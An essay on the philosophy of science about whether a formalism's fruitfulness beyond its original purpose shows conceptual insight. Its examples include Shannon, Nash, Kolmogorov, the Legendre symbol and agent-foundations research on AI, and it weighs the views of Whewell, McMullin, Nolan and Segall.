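# Fruitfulness beyond original purpose as a sign of conceptual insight

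## What counts as a use beyond the original purpose

A formalism is a set of precise definitions with the theorems or methods that rest on them, such as Euclid's geometry or the probability calculus. People usually build a formalism to solve a particular problem, but sometimes it also solves problems that its makers never had in mind. Many mathematicians, scientists and philosophers take this as a sign of insight. They reason that if definitions that suit one purpose also suit another, the makers probably found something real, not just a convenient way of talking about their own problem. Philosophers of science use "fruitfulness" and "fertility" for the capacity of a theory or concept to yield good results beyond those it was built to give, and they disagree about how much this capacity proves.

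Three well-known cases date from the mid-twentieth century. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure of how much information a single object contains, now called Kolmogorov complexity. Computer scientists later used it to prove theorems on subjects that seem to have nothing to do with information. The American mathematician John Nash defined Nash equilibrium in 1950 for games between players who choose their strategies deliberately. Biologists adopted it in the 1970s to explain the behaviour of organisms that do no strategic reasoning. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed his information theory, published in 1948, to find out how much traffic a noisy channel can carry. Statisticians, physicists, psychologists and biologists have since applied it to problems outside communication, with results that range from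 new theorems to little more than new terminology.

People who build formalisms have a practical reason to care about such cases, because they may have to decide whether to continue with a formalism decades before anyone can use it for its intended task. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difficulty with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealized solution, which was to treat the possible moves and replies as a branching tree and search it by backtracking. Nobody can build the whole tree, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. A reader in 1950 therefore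 had no strong chess program to show whether trees and backtracking were the right concepts for chess, and had to go by other signs, such as the clarity of the definitions or whether the same trees helped with some problem other than chess.

### Four things that pass for fruitfulness

Praise for a formalism's fruitfulness often runs together four different things.

Intended use applies a formalism to the problem its makers designed it for, as when a telephone engineer uses Shannon's theory to work out the highest rate at which a line can carry data. Outside uptake is adoption, for any purpose, by people outside the group that made the formalism. The engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who used error-correcting codes to recover faint signals from distant spacecraft were outsiders to Bell Laboratories, but they were working on the kind of problem Shannon had in mind. An unplanned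 use solves a problem that the makers were not designing for. For example, a biologist uses Nash equilibrium to explain why many animals settle a contest by display when they could injure each other. Vocabulary borrowing uses a formalism's terms without its mathematics, as when a consultant calls a disorganised office "high-entropy" without assigning any probabilities.

The four can overlap because they concern different things: who uses the formalism, what problem they apply it to, and whether they use its mathematics or only its vocabulary. An unplanned use can also come from someone close to the original work. In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, applied information theory to a new problem when he used it to work out how much of his money a gambler with inside information should bet.

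Outside uptake is the easiest of the four to measure, since anyone can count citations and textbooks, which probably explains why admirers of a formalism so often offer it as evidence. But uptake alone shows little. Engineers who use a theory of communication for its intended purpose confirm that it serves that purpose, however many of them there are, and wide use of its vocabulary may show only that the vocabulary is in fashion. The argument from fruitfulness to insight needs unplanned uses that rely at least partly on the mathematics. Recognising them requires checking whether the definitions, assumptions and theorems still hold in the new field.

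### Finding the original purpose

The claim that a use was unplanned is historical, and it can be checked in several ways. The founding paper normally states the problem its author set out to solve. Dates also help, because if people were already applying early versions of the formalism to the supposedly new problem, that problem may have shaped the definitions. It also helps to know who the first users were. If they all came from one field, the formalism's makers may well have been writing for that field, whatever purpose the paper's introduction gives.

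This evidence is less clear than it sounds, because some formalisms have several makers who were working on different problems. In his 1965 paper, Kolmogorov was trying to define the quantity of information in an individual object. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, had reached the same idea a little earlier while working on prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe Solomonoff's "induction problem", in which an agent receives one bit at a time from an arbitrarily complicated environment and must predict the bits that follow. They credit this problem with leading to Kolmogorov complexity, which is a fair account of how Solomonoff reached the idea but not of how Kolmogorov did, since he reached it independently. Whether prediction counts as an unplanned success of Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on whose purpose is treated as the original one.

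Published papers also leave out some of their authors' ideas. Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis has a passage, absent from the article he published the next year, about large populations of players who need not reason about the game and simply learn from experience which strategies work. This passage makes the later move into biology look less surprising than it does from the article alone, though it is not a theory of animal behaviour.

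It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the purpose. If Nash wanted to understand conflicts of interest in general, biology counts as part of his purpose, but if he wanted to know how rational people would play poker, even most of economics falls outside it. An admirer who wants to list many unexpected uses will choose the narrow description, and a sceptic will choose the broad one. The most defensible rule is probably to describe the purpose only as broadly as the problem that the founding paper both states and solves, and to distrust any description that somebody supplies after the later uses are known.

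Even under that rule, a use can be more or less unplanned. The least unplanned uses are ones the makers mention in advance as likely by-products but do not design for. For example, Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason well with limited powers of deduction. Their aim is to make advanced AI safe, but they also remark that a satisfactory theory could throw light on general intelligence more broadly. If an AI developer with no interest in safety used such a theory to build a better reasoning system, the makers would have foreseen that use without aiming at it.

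Kelly's gambling problem is somewhat further from the original purpose. It is new, but it still concerns random outcomes and a person who receives signals about them, which is close to Shannon's own material. Uses that lack something the makers relied on are more distant still. Nash's published argument concerns players who choose, whereas in biology natural selection takes the place of choice. Distant users generally have to adapt the formalism and so deserve some of the credit for the result, which complicates the natural thought that a more distant use is stronger evidence of insight.

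We learn the most about a formalism from an unplanned use when its makers had a narrow job in mind and no reason to make it more general than that job required. Calculus, by contrast, is so general that nobody thinks a new application reveals anything new about it.

### Theories, concepts and methods

Philosophers have mostly discussed fertility as a virtue of scientific theories. In *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, Nolan (1999) defines a theory as fertile to the extent that its modifications or descendants can, for example, explain new phenomena, resolve anomalies or unify things unexpectedly. His example is John Dalton's atomic theory of gases, which was very fertile although today's theories of gases differ from it in detail.

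Two parts of this definition deserve attention. Nolan separates fertility from breadth, which is a matter of how much a theory already covers. Fertility, when we look forward, is the chance that a later version will be significantly better than the present one. He also insists that the development be an improvement. A theory that keeps changing while its predictions get worse is not fertile, however busy it keeps its supporters. (He takes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin a further distinction, between proven fertility, which is a theory's record, and untested fertility, which is its promise.)

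A theory in this sense makes claims about the world that can be true or false. A concept, by contrast, rests on a definition, such as "The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it", which no observation could refute. The theorems that follow from this definition would hold even if nobody ever found a use for them. A method of proof can be valid or invalid, powerful or weak, but it does not describe anything. Someone can still use a concept to make a false claim, for instance that the fighting behaviour of a certain species has settled at a Nash equilibrium. If field observations contradict that claim, the biologist gives it up but has no reason to change Nash's definition.

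This changes what fruitfulness could be evidence for. People are tempted to conclude that a fruitful theory is true, or nearly true. The conclusion about a fruitful concept has to be vaguer, either that its definition picks out a distinction that matters in many places or that it fits an idea people had been trying to express. Nolan requires a fertile theory to develop towards correct predictions, but a definition alone makes no predictions. To check a definition, one has to look at what people have proved or explained with it and ask whether they could have done so as easily without it.

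Fruitful theories that later proved true or false therefore bear only indirectly on formalisms like Nash's. Shannon's information theory, despite the name, consists largely of definitions and theorems. It yields claims about the world only when someone adds a model of a particular channel or source, and when those claims are wrong, the error is usually in the model.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealized agents, pursued mainly to make advanced AI safe. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aimed to do for general intelligence what Shannon's trees did for chess. The method is to clear up confused concepts, or "deconfusion", which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example is infinity,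 which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now think about clearly, thanks to later work such as Georg Cantor's. One concept the field finds confused is choice. On the usual account, an agent chooses sensibly by comparing the action it takes with those it does not. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and that can therefore come to know what it will do. If the agent knows that it will not take action A, the probability of A is zero, so the standard formula for the probability of a result B given A, P(B|A) = P(B and A)/P(A), comes out as 0/0, and the agent cannot use it to make the comparison.

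Results of this kind are hard to test directly. Soares and Fallenstein write that a formal understanding of an AI system has two parts, a precise statement of the problem it should solve and a precise account of why that practical system can be expected to solve it. They say that the second part must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. Soares conceded in 2018 that one had to judge progress in deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with weak support from demonstrations. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, goes further and finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him, because he studies powerful agency and does not think that existing AI models display it. A commenter on Altair's essay objected that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either deserves little trust about anything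 stronger. This is a good objection to a finished theory, but it has less force against a researcher who is still looking for the right definitions and has no prediction yet to test.

Unplanned uses would provide evidence without having to wait for the intended application. One possible example is logical induction, a method of assigning and improving probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Rice and Manheim (2022) observe in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* that it addresses several problems in philosophical epistemology. Whether that goes beyond the original purpose depends on how one describes the purpose, since reasoning under logical uncertainty was on the 2014 agenda from the start.

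Rice and Manheim also report that none of the neighbouring academic disciplines has embraced the work or fully evaluated it. This is only weak evidence against the work. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked topics on which few people were working, and by 2018 MIRI had decided to keep much of its new research private, which removed most chances for outsiders to adopt it. The field has also stayed small. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that the institute had closed its agent foundations team. Work continues elsewhere. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series, with room for about 35 people.

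## The view that fruitfulness shows contact with something real

The English polymath William Whewell gave this view its classic statement in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). He noticed that a hypothesis framed to account for one class of facts sometimes turns out to explain a quite different class as well. He called this the consilience, or "jumping together", of inductions. One of his main examples was Newton's law of gravitation. Newton could argue for an inverse-square force from the motions of the planets round the sun. The same force also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the earth's axis that astronomers had known about since antiquity but had never connected with planetary orbits. Whewell thought that a false hypothesis adjusted to fit one class of facts could not also precisely fit another class if its author had not foreseen the connection.

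Whewell went further and claimed that consilience had never supported a hypothesis that later turned out to be false. This was too confident, because his other favourite example, the wave theory of light, then included an all-pervading ether that physicists have since given up. McMullin (2012), in *Values in Science*, a reprint of his 1982 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, reads Whewell as having partly recognised that judging a theory involves weighing its merits, which competent people may do differently. On this reading, Whewell then backed away from this idea and insisted that consilience would amount to proof in the long run. Later defenders usually make the weaker claim that an unforeseen success makes a hypothesis more probable.

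### A theory's record of growth

Ernan McMullin, an Irish philosopher and historian of science, based the argument on a theory's whole history rather than on single successes. He discusses untested fertility, or promise, only briefly in his 1976 essay on the subject, because it gives a scientist a reason to work on a theory but no reason to believe it. He measured proven fertility by a theory's success in extending to new areas and, in words Nolan quotes, "in suggesting the right modification at the right time." His argument depends on the modifications coming from the theory itself. Supporters can save almost any theory by patching it whenever it runs into trouble, and a history of such patches does not count in its favor.

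The kinetic theory of gases shows the difference. Segall (2009), in *The Fertility of Theories*, mentions it as a case where later versions are recognisably the same theory. In the simplest version a gas consists of molecules that take up no room and exert no forces on each other except when they collide. For a fixed quantity of gas (one mole) this gives the law PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. Real gases depart from the law, especially at high pressure. Anyone who takes the model seriously as a picture of a gas knows where to look for the fault, because real molecules must take up some room and may well attract one another. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both simplifications and obtained

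(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

where b allows for the room the molecules take up and a/V² for their attraction. The new equation fits real gases better. It also implies that a gas can condense into a liquid below a certain temperature, which the old one could not do at all.

Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, calls this kind of change de-idealisation: the scientist puts back a complication that he knowingly left out at the start. McMullin regarded such changes as the opposite of ad hoc repairs. (His own favourite example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, although Schindler argues that its history does not fit the account.)

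McMullin used these histories to defend scientific realism, which most people define, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, in terms of the truth or approximate truth of scientific theories. Its traditional rival is instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for organising and predicting observations. In his 1970 essay *The History and Philosophy of Science*, McMullin concedes that the instrumentalist wins if philosophers look at science only at a single moment, because he accounts for the same observations while claiming less. Over a longer period, the instrumentalist must also explain why a model helps scientists improve a theory. Van der Waals could not have learned from a table of pressures and volumes that he should allow for the size of the molecules. Human ingenuity explains why scientists kept thinking of modifications, but not why those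 suggested by the model kept working. McMullin's explanation is that the model roughly resembles what it represents.

He intentionally left this resemblance loose. He compared a good theory to a metaphor, which can prompt a reader to see things that do not follow from it logically. The van der Waals equation does not follow logically from the simple gas law either, so someone had to think of it.

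The argument also needs the historical premise that long-lived successful theories have generally grown in this way. Segall points out that each serious anomaly might instead have forced scientists to start again with an unrelated idea. He grants the premise for the sake of argument and attacks the next step. If realism explains the growth, later versions of a theory should be closer to the truth than earlier ones, and he finds no satisfactory account of how to measure that closeness. McMullin declined to supply one. He thought a theory could give real insight into the world without anyone being able to say how much. That seems fair for a geologist, who can believe that the continents ride on slowly moving plates without having a scale of truthlikeness. It is less comfortable for a philosopher who, like McMullin, ranks the successive versions of a theory.

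### Evidence that the maker did not use

Growth differs from prediction, although scientists often call both "fertility". In 1818 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. The idea seemed absurd, but an experiment soon found the spot. Segall counts this as strong confirmation but not as part of the theory's proven fertility, since the spot followed from the theory as Fresnel had left it. Van der Waals, by contrast, changed the theory he was working on to deal with departures from it that experimenters had already measured. In his 1982 address, McMullin uses "fertility" for both but puts more weight on a theory's capacity for growth.

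An unplanned use of a formalism can resemble either case. Sometimes the new users apply the definitions unchanged, and the success is like Fresnel's bright spot. At other times they have to adapt the formalism first, and then the question is whether they got the idea for the adaptation from the formalism or already had it.

Philosophers disagree about why a successful prediction should impress anyone more than a successful explanation of something already known. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning sequences of theories that keep a "hard core" of assumptions and adjust the rest. According to Schindler, Lakatos held that a programme makes progress only if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of these predictions eventually come true. Lakatos took "new" to refer to time, so a fact counted for a programme only if the prediction came before the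 discovery. It is hard to see why this order should matter so much. Segall cites work by Eric Scerri and John Worrall, who found that Dmitri Mendeleev's contemporaries were more impressed by how his periodic table ordered the known elements than by his correct predictions of new ones.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a better criterion in 1973. On his account a fact gives a theory special support if it was not among the problems that guided the theory's construction, even if everyone had known the fact for decades. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit of Mercury turns slightly faster than Newtonian theory allows. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference, about 43 seconds of arc per century, with no quantity in it that he could tune to get the right answer. (The example is less tidy than it looks. Einstein had tried out an earlier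 version of his theory on Mercury in 1913 and got 18 seconds, so the problem was certainly on his mind.)

According to Schindler, Worrall defends a similar criterion on the grounds that a scientist who uses a fact to build a theory can make sure the theory agrees with it, so the fact never puts the theory at risk. Segall borrows an analogy from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A crossword solver who works out a word from the clue alone, and then finds that it fits the letters already in the grid, has better reason to trust it than one who looked at the letters first and found a word to suit them. The letters may lead even an honest solver to accept a strained reading of the clue.

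The best reason for treating unplanned uses as evidence about a formalism is that its makers could not have tailored the definitions to a problem they did not have in mind. But later users choose which formalism to try and what in their field should correspond to its terms. If they already know the answer they want, they can make those choices to fit it. An unplanned use is therefore stronger evidence when the new problem leaves few such choices, or when the formalism gives a result the user did not expect.

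### Fruitful definitions in mathematics

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege considered what it would mean for a definition, as opposed to a theory, to be right. He held that definitions show their worth by being fruitful, and that a definition is worthless if mathematicians could delete it without leaving a gap in any proof. Many definitions only combine features that people already recognise, like "an even number greater than ten". Frege compared these to marking off an area on a map using existing lines. The more fruitful ones draw new lines. His example was the continuity of a function, which means, roughly, that one can keep changes in the output as small as one likes by keeping changes in the input small enough. Frege wrote that the consequences of such a definition are contained in it as a plant is contained in its seed, not as beams are contained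 in a house, so nobody can tell what will follow from the definition just by inspecting it.

Jamie Tappenden, a philosopher of mathematics, has developed Frege's idea since the 1990s. Mathematicians call some definitions natural and others artificial, and Tappenden argues that they are doing more than expressing taste. They can be wrong about which definitions are natural, and later mathematics can show that they were. One of his examples is the Legendre symbol, which Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced in 1798.

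The symbol, written (a/p), takes a whole number a and an odd prime p. Its value is 0 if p divides a. Otherwise it is 1 if some square number leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, and −1 if no square does. For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So (a/7) is 1 when a is 1, 2 or 4, and −1 when a is 3, 5 or 6.

The product of (a/p) and (b/p) always equals (ab/p), even though the definition looks contrived at first, with its three separate cases and arbitrary-looking values. For example, (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1, so their product is 1, and (15/7) is also 1 because 15 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 7. Most definitions of this sort lack this property. Suppose someone assigned 1 to the remainders 1, 2 and 3 and −1 to 4, 5 and 6. That rule is easier to state, but it fails because 2 and 3 both get 1 while their product, 6, gets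 −1.

Legendre wanted the symbol in order to state the law of quadratic reciprocity, which connects (p/q) with (q/p) for any two different odd primes:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^[((p−1)/2) × ((q−1)/2)].

Suppose we want to know whether any square leaves the remainder 5 on division by 101. For the primes 5 and 101, the exponent is 2 × 50 = 100, which is even, so the right-hand side is 1 and the two symbols must be equal. Dividing 101 by 5 leaves 1, which is a square, so (101/5) = 1. Hence (5/101) = 1 too, and such a square exists. One example is 45² = 2025, which is 20 × 101 + 5.

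Legendre designed his symbol for the uses described above. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used it for something else, in his proof that a sequence such as 3, 10, 17, 24, ... contains infinitely many primes, provided that its first term and its step have no common factor. When the step is an odd prime p, the hardest part of the proof is to show that the infinite sum (1/p)/1 + (2/p)/2 + (3/p)/3 + ..., in which each bracket is a Legendre symbol, is not zero. Legendre knew the problem, though, and had even assumed the answer in his own incomplete proof of reciprocity, so Dirichlet's use was not very far from the original purpose.

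The reciprocity law that Emil Artin proved in 1927 supports Tappenden better. It covers a much wider range of number systems, and the Legendre symbol turned out to be one of the simplest cases of the symbol that appears in it. The resemblance to Legendre's work may be unsurprising, since mathematicians had spent a century trying to generalise it, but their aims did not determine whether the theorems would be true.

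On this view, the distinction between squares and non-squares matters to many questions regardless of what mathematicians find convenient, and Legendre's odd-looking definition captures that distinction. One can hold this view without believing that remainders exist in some realm of their own. It is a more modest realism than McMullin's, and it suits formalisms better.

### The inference in numbers

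McMullin came close to a probabilistic version of the argument. In a 1996 passage that Segall quotes, he writes that a theory deserves some belief if it shows the resources "one would expect if it were (approximately) true". The argument also needs those resources to be less likely if the theory is not even approximately true.

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two halves. For a formalism, let S be the hypothesis that its central concept captures some structure that matters beyond the original problem, and let U be the discovery of an unplanned use within, for instance, thirty years. Then

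odds on S after U = odds on S before U × P(U given S) / P(U given not-S).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. To take invented numbers, suppose the odds on S start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and the chance of an unplanned use is 0.6 if the concept captures structure and 0.2 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.2 = 3, so one unplanned use raises the odds to 3 to 3, a probability of 50%. This is a large change, but still far from Whewell's certainty.

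On the same numbers, thirty years without an unplanned use would count against the concept. The chance of finding none is 0.4 if S is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the odds of S halve to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. But the size of this drop depends on how many people have tried to find a new use. If hardly anyone has, the chances of finding one might be 0.06 if S is true and 0.02 if it is false. Finding a use would still triple the odds, but finding none would multiply them by 0.94/0.98 and leave the probability at a little over 24%. The lack of unplanned uses for an obscure formalism is therefore very little evidence against it, even when a single use would be considerable evidence for it.

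Sceptics mainly dispute the 0.2 chance of an unplanned use without real structure. A famous formalism attracts many people who want somewhere to apply it, and some will succeed even if it is mediocre. If this raises the chance to 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2 and the final probability is only about 29%. Tripling the odds again for every further use would be a mistake for the same reason, because the first success draws attention to the formalism and makes later attempts more likely whether or not S is true.

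Other critics question the starting odds. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that arguments from success to truth tend to commit the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common true theories were among the candidates. If only one proposed concept in a hundred captures structure of the relevant kind, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. Nobody knows this rate, because nobody has a list of every formalism ever proposed. Critics object less to the 0.6, though it is too high for any formalism whose first unplanned use typically takes longer than the period in question. Nolan thinks that fertility matters only because of other virtues, so an assessor who had already counted those would count them twice by also counting fertility.

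## The view that fruitfulness is only a sign of other virtues

Philosophers who list the virtues of a good scientific theory usually name agreement with the evidence, simplicity, coherence and strength, which is how much information the theory gives about the world. They often add fertility as a fifth. Nolan accepts that fertility is valuable but argues that it does not need its own place on the list, because the other virtues explain its value. On this view, counting fertility separately would count those virtues twice.

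### What promise is worth

People sometimes call a theory fruitful because it raises many new problems. Nolan points out that this is odd praise. "Much room for improvement" is not a compliment on a school report, and if two theories are otherwise equal, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the one with more problems left to solve.

A fertile theory may still be more attractive to work on. Nolan takes from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn the explanation that scientists like fertile theories because these give them something to do. Like a theory's power to bring in research grants, Nolan says, this attraction may explain how scientists behave, but it gives nobody a reason to think that the theory is correct. Kuhn's own wording is a little different: in a 1977 passage that Segall quotes, he describes a scientist as drawn to a theory that promises "the concrete successes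 for which scientists are ordinarily rewarded". Success is a better thing to hope for than work, since a hopeless theory can keep people busy for a lifetime. In their book review *Chris Haufe’s Fruitfulness*, Schindler and Duerr (2025) also say that Kuhn did not reduce the virtues of theories to a matter of reward, although Haufe reads him that way.

Nolan compares a theory's promise to a lottery ticket, which has value before the draw only because it may win. Likewise, an undeveloped theory has value because a later version may be better. If it has a one in ten chance of becoming much better, that chance is worth roughly a tenth of the improvement, and the theory's promise adds no further value.

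It is harder to say how anyone can estimate the odds. Judging a theory's promise is useful only if it is easier than improving the theory. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that simple and familiar theories would be the fertile ones, because they are the easiest to think with. Nolan replies that quantum theory has been extremely fertile although it seemed very unfamiliar at first, and that many folk beliefs about everyday things are simple and familiar but not fertile.

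### Two theories with different pasts

Promise concerns what a theory may still achieve, so it cannot explain why a theory's past successes should count in its favour. McMullin, who distinguished proven fertility from promise, thought that they did count. Nolan examines this with an invented case. A theory, V1, conflicts with some new evidence, and scientists alter it to produce V2, which fits. They then remove a simplification from V2 to obtain V3, which makes a prediction in a new area, and the prediction comes true. Someone then proposes a completely new theory, U1, which fits the same evidence, is as simple and unified as V3, and makes as many interesting new predictions. The question is whether scientists should prefer V3 because of its past.

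Some people see no reason to prefer V3 to U1. Both theories fit the same evidence equally well, and if history had gone differently, an early U theory might have gone through all the revisions and V3 might have been the newcomer. Others feel that V3 has stood up to tests that U1 has not. Nolan does not try to settle this. He argues that anyone who prefers V3 must be relying on novel confirmation, the special support that Zahar and Worrall thought a theory gets from evidence it was not built to fit.

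The connection is not obvious, because a successful revision, such as van der Waals's equation, is different from a successful prediction, such as Fresnel's bright spot. Because scientists made V2 to fit the evidence against V1, that evidence was not novel support for V2.

Nolan offers two ways to connect them. One uses a "meta-hypothesis", a claim about theories, such as "The best theory of this subject will be of the V type." People could already believe this claim when they had only V1, so every later success of the V theories is fresh evidence for it. Even the evidence that refuted V1 may support the claim, if the V approach turned out to be able to accommodate that evidence. Someone who makes the same claim about U-type theories can point to the same facts, but people knew those facts before anyone had thought of a U-type theory. If fresh evidence counts for more, V3 belongs to the better-supported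 family.

The other way appeals to a general claim that successive versions of a theory share, rather than to theories about theories. Dalton's theory of gases contained the general claim that gases consist of small particles, whose behaviour explains the behaviour of the gas. Later versions changed Dalton's details but kept this claim, and their successes supported it. The latest version inherits some of that support, unlike a rival that denies the claim.

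Both explanations assume that fresh evidence counts for more, which many philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* quotes John Stuart Mill's reply to Whewell that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant. It also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before they have the evidence usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis credible. V3's past is no virtue at all if Mill and Keynes are right, and otherwise it matters because novel confirmation matters. Nolan concludes that proven fertility is not a fundamental virtue in either case.

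A theory's past is worth checking in practice even if Keynes was right. The example stipulates that V3 and U1 are equal in every other respect, but someone assessing a real new theory cannot be sure that its author did not strain it to fit the facts, as a crossword solver who looks at the letters first may strain an answer. V3's record is therefore evidence of its quality, although a perfect assessor would not need it.

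The same comparison works for formalisms. Suppose a formalism designed for one problem later solved nine others, and someone designed a second formalism last week to solve all ten. Anyone who only wants to solve those ten can use either. The older formalism gives more reason to expect success with an eleventh, because the newer one may contain a separate device for each of the ten. But if a mathematician proves that the two are equivalent, this reason disappears, because each can do whatever the other can.

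Nolan regards adapting a theory to a field it was not made for as a paradigm case of fertility, but he thinks the theory gains at least as much in breadth as in confirmation. Breadth is desirable, but it does not make a theory more likely to be correct, because a broader theory has more ways to be wrong. On this view, success in a new field supports a theory only if the theory could have failed there.

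### Segall's reply

Segall published a reply in 2008 and expanded it in his thesis. He concedes that the theory of gases fits Nolan's account, because anyone who believed in molecules could expect van der Waals's corrections. But he thinks most science is messier. His main example is work-hardening, an effect familiar to blacksmiths. After enough hammering, a horseshoe resists further shaping until the smith heats it again.

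Metals change shape when planes of atoms slide over each other, but early calculations greatly overestimated the force this takes. In 1934 G. I. Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed that crystals contain line-shaped defects, called dislocations, which let the sliding happen a little at a time, much as one can move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it. Taylor also explained work-hardening by an increase in the number of dislocations as the metal deforms. He could not say where the extra dislocations came from, and Charles Frank and Thornton Read suggested a mechanism only in 1950. Soon afterwards William Lomer and Alan Cottrell described how two dislocations can combine into a barrier that blocks others. Later experimenters, trying to decide between rival theories, found a law about how a metal's resistance to deformation depends on temperature. Segall argues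 that nobody could have predicted any of this from the general claim that metals deform by the movement of dislocations. Each step came from the details of the theory at the time, or from surprises in the laboratory.

This is convincing as history, but Nolan can accept it, because evidence can support a general claim that does not predict it in detail. Suppose that physicists have an 80% chance of finding a workable revision if dislocations are responsible, and a 40% chance if they are not. Finding one then doubles the odds that dislocations are responsible, even if nobody could have worked out the revision in advance. The general claim also received novel confirmation of the ordinary kind in 1956, when Peter Hirsch and two colleagues used an electron microscope to observe dislocations directly, moving in aluminium, more than twenty years after they were first proposed.

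Segall's objection that Nolan gives no rule for choosing the general claim is stronger. The claim could be that dislocations explain work-hardening, or that they explain all permanent changes of shape in metals. A historian who picks the claim afterwards can find one to fit almost any sequence of theories, and novel confirmation was supposed to rule out this kind of fudging. In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, Schindler asks what would stop Nolan from choosing "unobservables exist", which would make every success of atomic chemistry a novel success for that claim. This example does little damage to Nolan's view, because U1 presumably contains unobservables too, so the claim gives no reason to prefer V3. But Nolan needs a claim that scientists held at the start and that the rival contradicts, and there will not always be one.

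Schindler (2018), in *Theoretical Fertility without Novel Success*, goes further and calls this kind of fertility incompatible with novel success. That is true of the altered theory, since scientists alter it to fit the awkward evidence, and Nolan says much the same about V2. But the incompatibility does not follow for a general claim that the scientists held all along.

Segall's best objection is that Nolan answers a different question from McMullin's. McMullin wanted to know why scientists had been able to keep improving their long-lived theories, not whether to choose V3 over U1. Comparing two theories that are equally good today does not explain that improvement. Nolan's argument still limits how realists can use the history. An instrumentalist can agree that a record of success supports a theory, but take this to mean only that the theory will go on being useful. Nolan therefore doubts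 that fertility gives realists any new argument. Segall ends up closer to this conclusion than his reply suggests, because he prefers Hilary Putnam's internal realism, which holds that the world has no single correct description, to McMullin's view.

### Fruitfulness as the aim of a definition

Fruitfulness has a larger role in explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for improving concepts. Explication replaces a vague concept with one that should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. For example, "warm" is vague enough that two people may disagree about which of two rooms is warmer. Temperature is an exact replacement that agrees fairly well with ordinary judgements of warmth and appears in laws such as PV = RT. Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it helped people formulate many general statements, which are laws for empirical concepts and theorems for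 logical ones. Nolan would probably call much of this strength, because it concerns what people can already say with the concept, not how they might later improve on it.

In 2017 Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck called fruitfulness "ultimately the most significant requirement for an explication overall". They may mean that it outweighs the other requirements when they conflict. They may also be making the bolder claim that exactness and simplicity matter only because they help make a concept fruitful, which would reverse Nolan's order of explanation. Both positions can be right, because Nolan is asking what makes a theory good, while explication is a way of making conceptual tools.

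Dutilh Novaes and Reck also say that the goal is new knowledge about the phenomena to which the old concept applied. Taken strictly, this excludes many unplanned uses. For example, Nash gave an exact definition of a stable outcome among players who reason about what to do, so a discovery about how stags fight would not count, because it is not about such players.

The philosopher Mark Pinder avoids this restriction. He holds that a new concept is fruitful to the extent that adopting it would, in the ordinary course of inquiry, help achieve the theoretical goals that a person or institution has in replacing the old concept. In science, a goal is theoretical if achieving it would improve some theory in a standard respect, such as scope, coherence or explanatory power. Pinder, like Nolan, therefore explains the value of fruitfulness through other virtues.

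His main example is the definition of "planet". Astronomers had long managed without one, but early this century they discovered Eris, a distant body much like Pluto, and could not say whether it was a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered defining a planet, roughly, as anything that orbits the sun and is large enough for its own gravity to have made it round. Pluto and Eris would both have qualified. The definition it adopted also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which excludes them both.

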